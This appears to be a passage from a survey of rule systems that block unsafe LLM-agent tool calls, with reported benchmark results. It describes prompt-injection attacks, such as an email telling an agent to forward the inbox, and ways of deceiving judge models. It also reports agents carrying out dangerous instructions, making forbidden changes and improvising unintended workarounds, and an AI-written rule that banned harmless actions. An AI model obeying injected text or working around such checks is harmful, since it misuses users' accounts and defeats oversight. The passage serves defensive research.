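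Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if the program cannot extract it in the required format. Lee and colleagues recover such answers by other methods, so masking has fewer errors to fix. Their models also reason inside the required format, a case the proof does not cover.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the model and the format. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, both from 2025, lost no accuracy on average, with or without masking. GPT-5.4-nano gained 2.5 points when the prompt only asked for a format but lost 15.9 points with masking, mostly in formats other than JSON.

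A model's output can have a valid format and still be wrong. For example, a grammar can ensure that a bank transfer names a recipient and an amount, but not that the money goes to the right person. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that small models in particular may give wrong answers in a valid format.

### AgentSpec: a trigger, a condition and an action

Rules for tool calls can check the content as well. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for such rules. Each rule has a *trigger*, a *check* and an *enforcement*. One of their examples applies to an agent with access to a bank account:

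- Trigger: the agent is about to make a transfer.
- Check: the recipient is not a family member.
- Enforcement: ask the user.

If the user tells the agent to send $100 to Bob, meaning the user's son, the transfer goes through, but if the agent picks a different Bob, it has to wait for the user's approval.

A trigger can be a proposed action, a change in the environment or the end of the task. The check is one or more small functions that return true or false, and the rule applies only if all return true. These functions can read the user's request and the agent's earlier steps. There are four kinds of enforcement.

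| Enforcement | What happens | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The task ends | Nothing, because it takes no further steps |
| User inspection | A person allows the action or ends the task | The action's result, if the person allows it |
| Invoke an action | An action chosen in advance runs | The result of that action |
| Self-examination | The model plans a corrective action | That its proposal broke the rule |

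Wang and colleagues first tested the rules on an agent that writes and runs Python code. They gave it 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts (79 percent). In two categories, the rules flagged nothing because the agent's code did not contain the flaw it had been told to include. In the other 23 categories, they flagged 91 percent of attempts. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs as a user would and allowed 58 that they considered harmless.

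The second test used an agent that controls a household robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79 percent of the dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. The researchers wrote the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks, so the rules may work less well against hazards nobody has described.

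One rule stopped the robot from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of objects that may get wet. It covered 96 of the 250 dangerous cases. A version written by OpenAI's o1 model banned pouring altogether, which would prevent the robot from watering a plant.

Evaluating the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, while the agents' tasks took about 10 to 25 seconds. The evaluation time excludes any time a person takes to answer or the model takes to examine its own proposal.

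### Progent: blocking whatever no rule allows

AgentSpec lets an action through unless a rule stops it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) instead blocks every tool call that no rule allows. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments and either allows or forbids matching calls. The program checks the "forbid" rules first, and a call runs only if none of them matches and at least one "allow" rule does. Similarly, an event in a behavioral program occurs only if it is requested and not blocked.

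Progent is mainly a defense against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. The tasks are to summarize recent emails and post the summary on Slack, a messaging service. One of those emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent tries to, but no rule allows it to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

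The agent then receives a message that explains why the call was blocked, suggests trying other tools or arguments, and repeats the user's original task. In the example, the agent goes on to post the summary. A rule can also end the task or require input from the user.

Writing rules by hand for every request would take too long, so a language model writes them from the user's request. It can also propose changes as the agent learns more, for example by limiting Slack messages to one recipient once the agent knows the user's account name. But an injected instruction could influence these proposals. A constraint solver therefore checks whether

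every call the new rules allow is also one the old rules allowed

If so, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval, which was the case for 6 percent of the changes in the tests.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two sets of simulated tasks and attacks. Progent approved all changes to the rules automatically, to imitate a careless user. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo, which covers email, banking, travel and Slack, and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. When a person reviewed the rules and every request to widen them, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded.

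### Rules that depend on earlier results

Suppose a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week. The agent needs the tool for sending money, but the rule has to be written before the recipient and amount are known. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles this with rules about sequences of calls. The agent must first list the transactions, and it may then send money only if the recipient is a sender in that list and the amount also appears there. As with Progent, a language model writes the rules for each task.

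Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent completely. They then checked whether the rules still allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The table shows the share of attacks that the rules made impossible. The simpler method allows or forbids each tool for the whole task.

| Test | Attacks | List of allowed tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
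| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |

Toolathlon has longer tasks, and its attacks used tools that the tasks needed, so a list of allowed tools offered little protection. These figures are not comparable with Progent's, because Shi and colleagues counted attacks that succeeded in actual runs. A model that ignores an injected instruction lowers that count even if the rules would have allowed the attack.

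Sapien's rules had a small effect on ordinary work. Agents completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, depending on the model, and success on Toolathlon was within 4 percent of the result without rules. Some tasks failed because the model that wrote the rules wrote ones that didn't match the data. For example, one rule checked for the name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database had "London Luxury".

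Sapien made tasks slower, mostly because of the time needed to write the rules. Writing them for an AgentDojo task took 43 to 100 seconds on average, depending on the model, while an ordinary check took less than a millisecond. The average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 seconds without it. On Toolathlon, the average task time rose by about a quarter, from 548 to 679 seconds.

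### Recognizing an effect from text

A rule for DeepRM covers only eleven actions, and a rule for a robot can often use a speed or a distance. Tool calls are more open-ended because an argument can be an entire email or program, so applying a rule requires inferring from that text what the call will do. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) lists further differences from the programs that security monitors traditionally watched: a rule's condition may be a fallible judgment, some effects cannot be undone, and untrusted text can influence what the agent proposes.

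A tool that sends money is fairly easy to check because the recipient and the amount are separate arguments. A tool that runs any Python program is much harder to check, and Tiffany and colleagues disabled such a tool in their Toolathlon tests.

Some conditions depend on the meaning of text, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document. Sapien can use another language model to give a yes-or-no answer, but an attacker might deceive that model too. More than 80 percent of the attacks that Sapien's rules did not rule out depended on this kind of judgment.

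One option is to block every action whose effect is unclear or that lacks explicit permission. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a strict version of this on DTap, a set of simulated attacks and ordinary tasks. The agents could read public data and the customer's own records but could not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent, but the success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, task success stayed at about 75 percent while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent.

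Another option is to watch what a program does to the computer. *ActPlane* (2026) does this in the operating system, enforcing rules generated automatically from the task description. It stopped the unsafe operation in 78 of the 106 tasks that ended unsafely without it.

Neither approach covers harm that the agent causes through its written reply, such as bad medical advice. In DTap's customer service and travel tasks, attacks through the reply succeeded 30.2 percent of the time with LeanGuard and 41.0 percent of the time without it.

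LeanGuard also comes with a mathematical proof that its checker applies the rules as written, but the rules can still be wrong. A language model drafted part of them from written company policies, and the researchers corrected them by hand. *ToolGuardian* (2026) similarly notes that a rule can give the same verdict every time without being correct or complete.

### What a refused agent does next

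A refused tool call normally leaves the outside world unchanged, and the agent can use the refusal message to make a new plan. A robot, by contrast, can end up in a position it never trained in when a safety filter pushes it aside.

Sankar and colleagues tested whether it matters what an agent is told when a rule blocks its tool call. Five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, handled simulated customer requests in retail, air travel and telecom. There were three groups of 1,390 runs each. The first group had no rules. In the second, a blocked agent was told only that its call had not run. In the third, it was also told which rule it had broken and given a hint, such as to ask the customer for confirmation.

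| Measure | No rules | Refusal only | Refusal with reason and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions refused | – | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions later carried out with the requirement met | – | 34 | 48 |

The reason and hint reduced repeated attempts. In the earlier test with Qwen3-8B, a note that an action had not run did little to stop the model from choosing it again, so giving a reason appears to help more. But agents met the missing requirement and carried out the action in only 9.1 percent of cases, up from 5.5 percent. The two-point gain in completed tasks could easily be due to chance.

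The agents made at least 33 forbidden changes without rules and none with them. The rules blocked hundreds of calls in each group, so many of those calls would probably have done no lasting damage. Some were attempts to use tools that only the customer could operate.

An agent's recovery from a refusal also depends on whether it has another way to do its task. On Toolathlon, agents using Sapien resolved 84 percent of blocked actions within one retry. On AgentDojo, agents followed only 17 of 54 refusals with an allowed call. Most of those refusals blocked the change that the task required, such as updating a payment, so the agent had no acceptable alternative. Sapien told the agent which condition its call had failed, but this does not help if the condition is wrong.

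Blocking a call can also help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases where a forbidden change would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible.

The ability to plan again also has a drawback: Tiffany and colleagues note that agents sometimes improvise workarounds their users did not intend.

A program can also itself look for a permitted call, as a safety filter looks for the nearest safe movement. Sankar and colleagues wrote a search that changes a refused call's arguments and proves that the rules allow the result. Of 1,613 refusals, 252 were due to the values of the arguments, and the search found a permitted change for 88 of these, usually within a few milliseconds. Most of the changes sent a refund to the customer's original payment method.

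The search ran after the experiment, so the agents never received these corrections. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same correction itself, and it completed the task in 16 of those 22. In the other 66 cases, it completed the task only 7 times. The corrections therefore look useful, although the agents that found them may have had easier tasks.
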